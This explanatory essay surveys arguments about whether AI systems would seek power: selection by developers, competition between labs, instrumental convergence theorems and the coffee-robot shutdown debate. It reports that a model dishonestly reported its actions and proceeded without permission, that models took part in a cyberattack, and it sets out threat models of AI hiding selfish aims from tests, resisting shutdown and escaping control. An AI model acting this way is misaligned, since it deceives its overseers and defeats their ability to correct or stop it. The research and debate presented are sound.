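Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI which understands how developers choose among systems might hide its selfishness until it was safe to show it. They answer that this argument risks being circular, because a system has no reason to hide selfish aims unless it already has them. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

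The demand for a gradual build-up is reasonable, but the charge of circularity seems too strong. A selection argument only has to explain why a selfish variant spreads once it exists, and the first one can arise by accident. The variant doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because it will pass developers' tests if it happens to behave well in the situations they test and badly only elsewhere. The objection still needs evidence that the tests miss such variants often enough, and for long enough, to outweigh everything else developers select for.

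Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that, without a breeder, AI systems that sought dominance and resisted shutdown could well take over. They say systems would have "gone feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. They borrow an image from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled jungle fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to make more of themselves. But they argue that even escape from human control might not lead to this, because intelligent AIs might plan their own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. Such planning would not protect people if those AIs had harmful aims.

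In the 2026 Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry again argued that selection alone does not imply selfishness, because "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction". He was responding to an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments.

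The disagreement is therefore largely about how close the ecosystem is. Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues overstate the danger. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective prevention of serious or irreversible harm. The principle supports taking precautions now, but it isn't evidence that AI systems are about to escape their breeders' control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

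### Whether competition loosens the breeder's hand

A breeder who wants gentle dogs can keep only gentle dogs, but an AI company that wants safe systems may still release less safe ones because it expects to lose customers to a rival that does. If every company reasons this way, the market can select for traits that none of them would have chosen. Hendrycks's argument then holds in a weaker form, in which people still control reproduction but competition determines much of what they select.

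Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make a technology safer. Passengers care about crashes, so airlines compete partly on their safety records. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would lower its safety standards. In these industries, regulation and liability added to the pressure from customers.

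Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in many more ways than a nuclear plant, where regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant. They also acknowledge that developers can't fully explain why their systems behave as they do. But breeders produced tame animals without knowing anything about DNA, and Boudry and Friederich conclude that people can shape a system through selection without understanding it. They concede that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when it produced poisonous potato varieties.

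Another weakness of the comparison with airlines is that a passenger who chooses a careless airline risks being in the crash, while a firm that chooses a careless AI agent may pass much of the harm to someone else. Customers may also be unable to see the trait that matters, as when training on customers' choices made El and Zou's seller slightly more misleading. Customers' choices make a product safer only if customers can recognise danger and have a reason to avoid it.

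Companies' own statements show that they adjust to one another. OpenAI says it may change its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, though it promises to do so cautiously, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that Anthropic had pledged to pause in certain circumstances but withdrew the pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world would be less safe if one laboratory stopped while its rivals continued. That may be a sincere judgement about safety, but it also means that one company's standards depend on what others are willing to do.

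Yet in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks to strengthen its controls after some of its models took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs until it had set higher standards, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack. Anthropic didn't slow down, maintaining that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

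In September OpenAI cancelled the release of a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) gives the fullest account. In tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people would want, Astra was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it would continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), neither newspaper that broke the story gave a new release date.

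This is good evidence that a developer can act as a breeder even under commercial pressure. OpenAI gave up a model that was better at completing difficult tasks alone because it had traits the company didn't want. The case also shows why a breeder has to keep checking, since dishonesty and overreach had increased between versions even though OpenAI was trying to avoid them. Neither trait proves that the model wanted power. An agent may exceed its instructions because its training rewarded only finishing the task. How a single training run favours some traits over others is a separate question from selection among finished models.

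Zeff says major developers rarely cancel a release for this reason. Companies that use AI models also select among them. Many run open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, partly because these models are cheap.

These companies decide which models spread, and they select partly on price, which doesn't by itself favour selfish systems. If a self-interested model is no cheaper or more useful than an honest one, the covariance in the Price equation is zero and selection on price makes self-interest neither more nor less common. But a bad trait is harder to remove from models that companies can download. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not given anyone the weights. Once thousands of companies hold copies of a model and can retrain them, its developer can't recall it, and a single firm's tests no longer protect everyone. The models remain domesticated, since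 people still decide what to run, but they have many breeders with different standards and no common plan.

So the selection argument is most convincing as a warning about how control could weaken. In the illustration, competition might raise the variant's advantage above 5%, for example by rewarding agents that work without asking permission. It might also lower the share that developers catch. Either change could reverse the result. The events of 2026 don't establish the size of either effect, and they don't show AI systems reproducing in competition with one another without people choosing among them.

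### Whether better values can compete

A broader worry applies even when AI systems do exactly what their owners want. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes how one competitor can gain an edge by giving up something they all care about. The others must then give it up too or fall behind, and once everyone has, they have all lost it and no one has an edge. Alexander named this pattern after Moloch, a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, and El and Zou used the name in the title of their study.

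The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the problem in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He thinks that Alexander's essay doesn't adequately separate two problems. The first is the negative-sum contest, in which everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. They could end the race with an agreement they both trusted, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make such agreements easier.

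Agreement doesn't help if some competitors want the outcome that the others want to avoid. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy's resources lets an agent reach the next galaxy 1% faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else would refuse, but a locust would accept and might win the race. A locust has no reason to sign a treaty against burning galaxies, because it wants to burn them.

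In many contests, though, caring about things other than winning is not necessarily a handicap. Suppose two agents can increase their resources by 5% a round. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fifth of its gains on things it values and so grows by 4%. After about 72 rounds, the reinvestor has twice as much. But the other agent could also have reinvested everything and spent the proceeds at the end. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used the name "strategy-stealing assumption" for the general idea that agents with good values can adopt whatever strategy works for their rivals.

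Carlsmith suspects that this assumption fails in important ways. An agent with good values may refuse to lie or steal, or may have to protect vulnerable humans whom its rivals can ignore. If the winning strategy causes great suffering, using it would defeat the agent's own goals. An agent that never stops to consider whether its plan is wrong can also act sooner than one that does. These problems would remain even if developers could give AIs the values they intended.

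Preventing locusts from arising or becoming powerful carries its own dangers. Whoever enforced the limits on growth or military strength would need great foresight and control, and might become a tyrant or stop people from learning and experimenting. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on locust-like values. One reader objected in the comments that this overestimates the threat, putting the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%. From that estimate, which depends on technology that nobody has built, the reader concluded that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value.

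Carlsmith's discussion bears most directly on whether power could become a final goal. He suggests that agents which begin to value a means for its own sake may gain an advantage, so competition could gradually push a population towards the locusts. An agent that values power only as a means will at some point use it up, or decline to sacrifice too much for more, while an agent that values power itself never has a reason to stop seeking it. This advantage exists only where strategy-stealing fails, because otherwise a patient agent with quite different values gathers power just as effectively.

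## The view that power helps almost any goal, with or without rivals

An agent that has never had a competitor may still seek power, because power helps with almost anything else it might want. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. More computers would improve its chances, so it might turn the whole planet into computers, killing everyone to use their atoms. It would do this without having a rival or wanting to outrank anyone.

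On this view, an agent with a goal and enough foresight to compare plans has a reason to prefer plans that leave it with more resources and options, even if it has no history of contests or selection.

### From a list of useful means to an argument about catastrophe

Tarsney traces the idea mainly to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, who listed things that would be useful for a very wide range of final goals. The most obvious is staying in existence. Another is keeping one's goals unchanged. If someone changes a machine's goal from more paperclips to fewer, the world will probably end up with fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to prevent the change. The list also includes resources, information and better thinking. Neither writer emphasized the word "power", but later researchers noticed that nearly everything on the list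 is a way of having it.

Bostrom also held that intelligence and final goals are independent, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. If that is right, making a system more intelligent doesn't by itself make it care about people, and an intelligent system with odd goals will be good at seeing how power would serve those goals.

Carlsmith built the best-known argument from here to catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out its six steps, which are claims about what will happen by 2070:

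1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible price.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

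Carlsmith put the first of the six steps at about 65% and made each later step conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. He does not forecast that all six will hold. If every step were 80% likely given the earlier ones, the conclusion would be only about 26% likely. Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps. Power helps with so many goals that developers may struggle to find a useful one it doesn't help with, and a system with the wrong goal will usually have some reason to seek power.

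Most people have goals and foresight, yet few try to take over anything. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that their circumstances make trying a poor choice. Hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the chance of success is small, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He gives three conditions for serious concern about an AI system. It must be an agent that can plan strategically, its motives must extend over long periods, and its incentives must make seeking power its best choice. He expects the first two to arise by default. The third depends on how easily the system could take over and how well human controls work. He says the classic argument takes the third condition for granted because it concerns a system so far ahead of everyone else that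 it could take over in many ways with little risk of failure.

### A measure of power

Critics suspected that the idea came entirely from imagining machines as people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a proof to find out whether it had another basis. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that learns from reward.

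A Markov decision process has a set of states, such as the positions on a game board, and a set of actions that move the agent between them. The probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function *R* assigns each state a number for how desirable it is under the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. The optimal value *V\*ᴿ*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from state *s*.

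That total measures how well the agent can pursue one goal. Power is the ability to pursue many, so Turner and colleagues average over reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[*V\*ᴿ*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

E is the average over the distribution of reward functions we choose. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front, (1 − γ) / γ, turns the total into a per-step rate. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is γ / (1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction brings it back to 1. Without the fraction, the totals would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

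An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The definition does not refer to other agents.

### Counting the goals that favour more options

A small example shows why such actions tend to be good. It extends one that Turner posted as TurnTrout, in which college leads to a choice of two careers and trade school leads to a third.

A machine at a fork can go left or right. If it goes left, it reaches state A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it picks B, C or D and stays there forever. Suppose it maximizes only its long-run average reward, so the rewards at the fork and the junction don't matter. If the four end states have different rewards, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank them.

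| Best end state | Number of rankings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Left |
| B | 6 | Right |
| C | 6 | Right |
| D | 6 | Right |

Going right is best for 18 rankings and going left for 6. The machine's POWER can be calculated by drawing each state's reward at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. A single draw averages 1/2, which is the POWER of A. The best of three draws averages 3/4, which is the POWER of the junction. At the fork, where all four end states are still open and only the long run counts, POWER is 4/5. Either move gives up some POWER, but going right gives up much less.

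Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping rewards. If A is best in a ranking, swapping the rewards of A and B makes B best, so the machine should go right. Every ranking that favours left is therefore paired with one that favours right, which means that at most half of the rankings can favour left. Rankings in which C or D is best also favour right, which gives right a majority.

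The theorem extends this to any environment where the end states on one side include a matching copy of those on the other, provided the two sides are suitably separate. An end state can also be a cycle that the agent keeps going round. For any reward function, at least as many of the ways to shuffle its rewards among the states favour ending up on the larger side as on the smaller.

Now let A be the state of being switched off. Because A is a single state with no way out, avoiding it is best under most shuffles, and the more alternatives there are, the larger the majority. Turner and colleagues give the video game Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to one "game over" state, while other directions keep thousands of possible futures open. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, including many that have nothing to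 do with the game's usual score.

It is not true by definition that most goals favour the move that leads to more POWER. Turner and colleagues constructed a case in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for twice as many of the randomly drawn goals. This can happen because POWER depends on how much the agent can get on average, while counting goals shows only how many favour each move.

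### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem covers optimal policies in fully observable environments with finitely many states. Real systems are rarely optimal, and Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that a person who buys a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best one that exists. Under this version, what counts as seeking power depends on what the agent has learned. In their illustration, one direction leads to two end states that are easy to reach. The other leads to three, but two of those can each be reached by only one action among an astronomical number. An agent that knows everything has more power if it goes towards the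 three, while one that hasn't found those actions has more if it goes towards the two.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement of optimality. Their result covers any decision procedure that can be redirected toward different outcomes by changing a setting, including every procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this result to trained systems, concluding that insofar as a trained policy optimises the reward function used in training, it will tend to seek power for most settings of that function.

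Turner later doubted that the condition holds. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024; "x-risk" means existential risk), he wrote that confusion about reward had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power. During training, reward controls how strongly the algorithm adjusts the network after each action. This does not make reward the network's goal, and the network may end up pursuing something else.

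Turner also rejects the step from "most goals have this property" to "training will probably produce a goal with this property". A similar count would predict that neural networks can't generalise, since almost none of the functions that perfectly fit a set of worked additions give the right answers to new sums. In practice networks learn to add, because training doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit. He now describes his two papers on power as irrelevant counting arguments.

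This is a strong reason not to read the theorem as a forecast, though some parts of Turner's warning have held up better than others. In 2024 he could write that reinforcement learning had never produced a system that deliberately sought to maximise reward. Later tests by Højmark and colleagues, in which o3's behaviour followed its beliefs about the grader, make that claim harder to defend, though not impossible. Turner's essay also excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents. When a reader asked about very long training on real outcomes, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea, because training for agency may well produce agency.

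### Whether a useful means is one that agents will take

Thorstad makes a different objection, which would apply even if we knew that AI systems had goals and pursued them well. He separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
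- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition states the first claim and infers the second from it. Thorstad points out that the first claim is about single goals, whereas agents usually have several. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The third claim is stronger still. Nearly everyone seeks some money, but few do great harm to others to get it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

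Carlsmith's argument depends on something like the third claim, and misalignment alone doesn't establish it. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad says the argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that could come to value something else enough to outweigh it. He doubts that ordinary training errors would produce either kind of system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that, when told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best, and it refused for the right reasons.

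That exchange is weak evidence about motives. It shows that the model recognises an atrocity when someone describes one, but a system can understand a value without acting on it during a long task. GPT-6.1 Astra was much more capable, and OpenAI still found in tests that it would carry on without permission when that might be unsafe. But Thorstad is right that the known failures, including this one, don't come close to indifference to the fate of humanity.

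Thorstad first replies that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as disempowering people. A system might resist shutdown in order to save whales, and more power in the formal sense would put it in a better position to do so. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

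Thorstad then challenges the counting itself. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. In the fork example, suppose going left leads to nine dream states instead of A, and the agent can settle in any of them. There are now twelve end states, and the best one is in Dreamland for 9/12 of the rankings. Going left is now better for as large a majority of rankings as going right was before.

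The theorem's defenders must make an awkward choice between accepting that developers can solve the shutdown problem by building a Dreamland and saying that a sensible agent would see the dream states as much the same. If they say the latter, they can no longer count states as a guide to what agents want.

A defender should probably take the second option. Switching a machine off prevents it from affecting most of what happens afterwards, and sheep-counting doesn't restore that influence. But this answer assumes that the machine's goals concern the outside world and not its own inner states. That is plausible for a system that runs a factory, but the theorem was meant to need no assumptions about the machine's goals.

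Thorstad's last point is that shuffled goals have no bearing on the agent itself. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. If training reliably teaches an AI to put human welfare above its own survival, the number of other goals it might have had is equally irrelevant.

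The theorem can't resolve this objection, because it doesn't model how agents acquire goals. But Carlsmith's fourth step is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents. If one sufficiently capable system could do the damage, the danger would remain even if most AI agents were as restrained as most people. The argument would then depend more on how such a system might arise and escape notice than on a tendency that agents share.

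In response to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Tarsney gives the usefulness of power a more modest role. If agents with most goals would seek power, and intelligence doesn't rule those goals out, then before first releasing a powerful system, developers may find it hard to be *extremely* confident that training has removed the tendency. A 50% chance that it remains would be far too high. The dispute is then about how reliably developers can shape goals, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether that will be difficult.

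### When options cannot be ranked by power

Tarsney's own result concerns how much we could predict from the thesis about agents whose goals we don't know. He models a situation as a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every final outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He then imagines an agent with randomly generated goals, in the sense that we have no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another.

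If one situation offers every lottery that another offers, and others too, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival mostly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Free information is similar, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

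Gallow objected that claims of this sort are nearly true by definition. Tarsney replies that they still have consequences, because an agent that would gain from a wider range of lotteries will accept some loss or risk to get it.

Real choices usually involve trade-offs, however, and then the thesis may not determine which option gives more power. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. The better choice depends on what the agent wants.

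| Agent's goal | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please takes the veto to protect itself from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please takes the boost to make its single good outcome more likely. Tarsney proves that any measure of power that ranks every pair of situations will sometimes fail to predict which one a random agent prefers, unless we know something about how the agent's goals arose.

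The main exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, or something near it, because being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent wants. But the attempt might fail. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to the agent, a failed attempt 0, and carrying on as before *v*. An agent that maximises expected value will make the attempt only if its chance of success is greater than *v*. An agent that expects to achieve little otherwise, with *v* = 0.3, will try at any chance above 30%, while one that is already close to satisfied, with *v* = 0.9, needs a chance above 90%.

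This makes Carlsmith's third condition more precise. Good controls reduce the chance of success, and giving a system most of what it wants by ordinary means raises *v*. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative about what AI systems will do in a world of many capable agents and institutions, where grabbing power is risky and rules out other good things. It is much more informative if one system could get far ahead of everyone else.

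### What this implies about rank

Unlike power, rank always involves other people, so on this view an agent will seek status only where deference gives it something it can use. Minsky's machine might cultivate people's good opinion while they still control the computers, but it would have no interest in their admiration once it is dismantling the planet.

Tarsney uses a group of friends ordering a pizza to show how deference can give people power. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would go along with anything else one of them suggested. They therefore all have absolute power over the pizza at once, and none of them had to gain a higher position than the others to get it. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power begins to limit another's. How far unrelated goals make agents rivals is a separate question.

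An AI agent that works among people depends on a more practical kind of deference. If a company lets its most trusted agents spend money and act without approval, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to become trusted. It might do this by working well or by flattering the person who decides. It could also make itself so hard to replace that people give way to it. The view predicts that the agent will have no general preference between prestige and dominance and will use whichever gets more cooperation for less effort and risk.

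This view also predicts that an agent that values rank purely as a means will turn down a higher position that brings no new resources or freedom, and will prefer obscurity if prominence would attract closer supervision. People, however, often compete for titles that carry no authority and resent slights from strangers they will never meet again. If an AI system made real sacrifices for rank of that kind, the usefulness of power could not explain it, and we would have to explain it by a habit left over from training, imitation of people, or a drive for dominance in its own right.

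## The view that a drive for dominance is separate from intelligence

People may compete for empty titles because evolution gave them a taste for rank. If so, a machine with a different origin need not share that taste, however intelligent it becomes. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued for this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence helps achieve a goal but does not supply one, and, like horns, it does not itself create a drive to dominate. Intelligence and the drive to dominate seem connected to us because intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise in rank and reproduce.

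Zador and LeCun suggest that if we had evolved from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation rather than dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans mostly live alone. The females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

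They give no measurements, but the comparison within a species is useful because male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence. It also suggests a limit to the argument, since male elephants fight because winning brings them mates, and an AI that is rewarded in training for outranking others would be in a similar position, whatever its ancestry. Zador and LeCun say that AI never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. Developers and customers do select among AI systems, although Boudry and Friederich argue that this kind of breeding need not produce selfishness.

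The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He thinks people who fear a robot takeover confuse thinking with wanting. Human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. Pinker attributes such goals to "a circuit in the limbic brain of a certain species of primate". A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

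The shmoos illustrate that intelligence and self-sacrifice could go together. The phrase "just as easily" adds a stronger claim about how often designers would end up with such a system. Supporting that claim requires evidence about how training forms goals.

### Russell's coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks this argument about drives misses the danger. He answered Zador and LeCun in a Facebook thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Russell described a robot that earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Pressing the button is part of the robot's best plan, although nobody gave it hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power.

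Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, and the person has probability *p* of switching the robot off before it delivers. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better for any *p* above zero.

Zador replied that people would retaliate. If retaliation stops the robot with probability *q*, pressing is worth 1 − *q*, and the robot gains by pressing only if *q* is less than *p*. LeCun replied that designers would put a safeguard in the objective. If the objective subtracts *h* for harming a person, pressing is worth 1 − *h*, so any *h* greater than *p* prevents it.

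All three are right about the robot they describe, but they disagree about whether designers will manage to penalise everything that matters. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect itself without killing anyone, for example by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid, and a penalty for harming people wouldn't necessarily rule it out. But the calculation also shows that the robot's motive can be weak. Interfering gains it only *p*, so if its owner hardly ever switches it off, a little effort or risk makes interference a bad plan.

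LeCun argued more generally that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in ones. Otherwise, he said, it would be hard to explain why orangutans, which are not social animals, don't try to dominate. A simpler explanation is that orangutans would gain little from dominating others, in which case we can't infer from their behaviour how an agent that would benefit from control would act. LeCun also pointed out that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of tasks that end, but a system that manages a company's supplies has an ongoing job, so it would still have a reason to protect itself.

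Pinker and Russell discussed a similar question in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker observed that his iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because it serves the colony and not itself. Russell claims only that an agent has reason to protect itself while that helps with its goal. The iPhone makes no plans, so it is a poor test of this claim. The bee is a better test, but it fits the claim, because a bee that died before reaching the intruder would be no use to the colony.

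Pinker also said that a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent. He had written in 2018 that balancing conflicting goals and working out what people mean are part of intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between thinking and wanting. It takes intelligence to understand that nobody wants coffee at the cost of a life, but an agent that understands this will act on it only if it also cares. Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish.

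Russell also did not think that giving a machine more goals would solve the problem. Any list of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and it will leave things out. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among human values, but many people would be upset if a machine turned the sky orange with pink stripes.

Both sides made concessions. Russell said he knew of no serious researcher who thought the problem was a will to dominance. He also didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because we would probably get early warnings. Pinker accepted that a very powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, and that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community. In the earlier debate, Zador agreed that nobody had solved how to give machines goals that match human values. LeCun agreed that people can't foresee every effect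 of an objective, so they must be able to change it. He said Facebook had stopped selecting content to maximise clicks, which Russell took as proof that a company had already given a powerful system the wrong objective.

Russell accepts that intelligence doesn't come with a drive for dominance, but denies that this makes AI safe. In 2019 LeCun could also object that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but systems now carry out long tasks alone. Overreach such as GPT-6.1 Astra's doesn't require a desire to dominate.

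### Whether intelligence is the same as power

Some definitions of intelligence blur the difference between being clever and being powerful. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) considers a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. He says that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by that definition. This definition is almost the same as that of power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Using it to argue that a more intelligent AI will have more power is therefore circular.

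Patel argues that if intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, don't hold the most power. Donald Trump is powerful because the US government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, gives him authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives. But he thinks that current training, which makes systems good at specific valuable tasks such as coding, improves a kind of intelligence that is only weakly connected to power.

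Patel's criticism of the definition is right, but we can fix the definition by measuring how much an agent achieves from a given starting position. This separates the effects of an agent's intelligence from those of the power it already holds. By this measure, Stalin's achievements as Soviet leader are weak evidence of his intelligence, because he had a state to carry out his orders. His rise to that position is better evidence.

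The comparison between people is less convincing. The differences in intelligence between politicians and physicists are small compared with the gap researchers have in mind when they discuss superintelligence, so ambition, charm and luck can decide who rules. Similarly, height may be a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, but it still matters in basketball.

Patel's own account of groups also weakens the reassurance. He says that Trevithick gained little from his intelligence, but that having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Developers can run thousands of copies of one model. A reader who replied to Patel argued that people must combine different talents to achieve anything large, which gives power to whoever can direct them, whereas near-identical copies could pursue shared goals together. If the copies did share goals, which the reader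 assumes, they might become powerful as a group even without political skill. Patel's argument is about whether an AI could get power, so none of this shows whether it would want power.

### Where a human drive for status might come from

If intelligence doesn't give people their desire for status, something else must. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes traces much of it to what he calls "approval reward" in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. He thinks of the brain as a learner with a built-in reward function, which makes pain bad and food good when we are hungry. Part of that function responds to other people's feelings, and it works roughly as follows:

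1. You are with a friend, Zoe, and each of you is paying attention to the other.
2. If Zoe seems to feel good, your brain produces a reward. If she seems to feel bad, it produces the opposite.
3. Your brain learns from these signals, so you come to want Zoe to like you and what you do.
4. The same signals begin to occur in similar situations, including when you are alone and imagine what Zoe would think.
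5. You therefore take pride in things she would admire even when nobody is watching, and you want to have the kinds of desires that would impress her.

Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day in most people, and that it leads them to seek credit, avoid blame, follow norms and pursue status. This status is mainly prestige, because it depends on other people's good opinion. In *Social status part 2/2*, he also proposed an innate "drive to feel feared", which would fit dominance better. The human desire for rank may therefore come from at least two drives.

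The theory is speculative, and Byrnes is still revising it. He places the circuit in a few hypothetical groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. In June 2026 he advised readers to skip an earlier essay, *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, and read his newer work instead.

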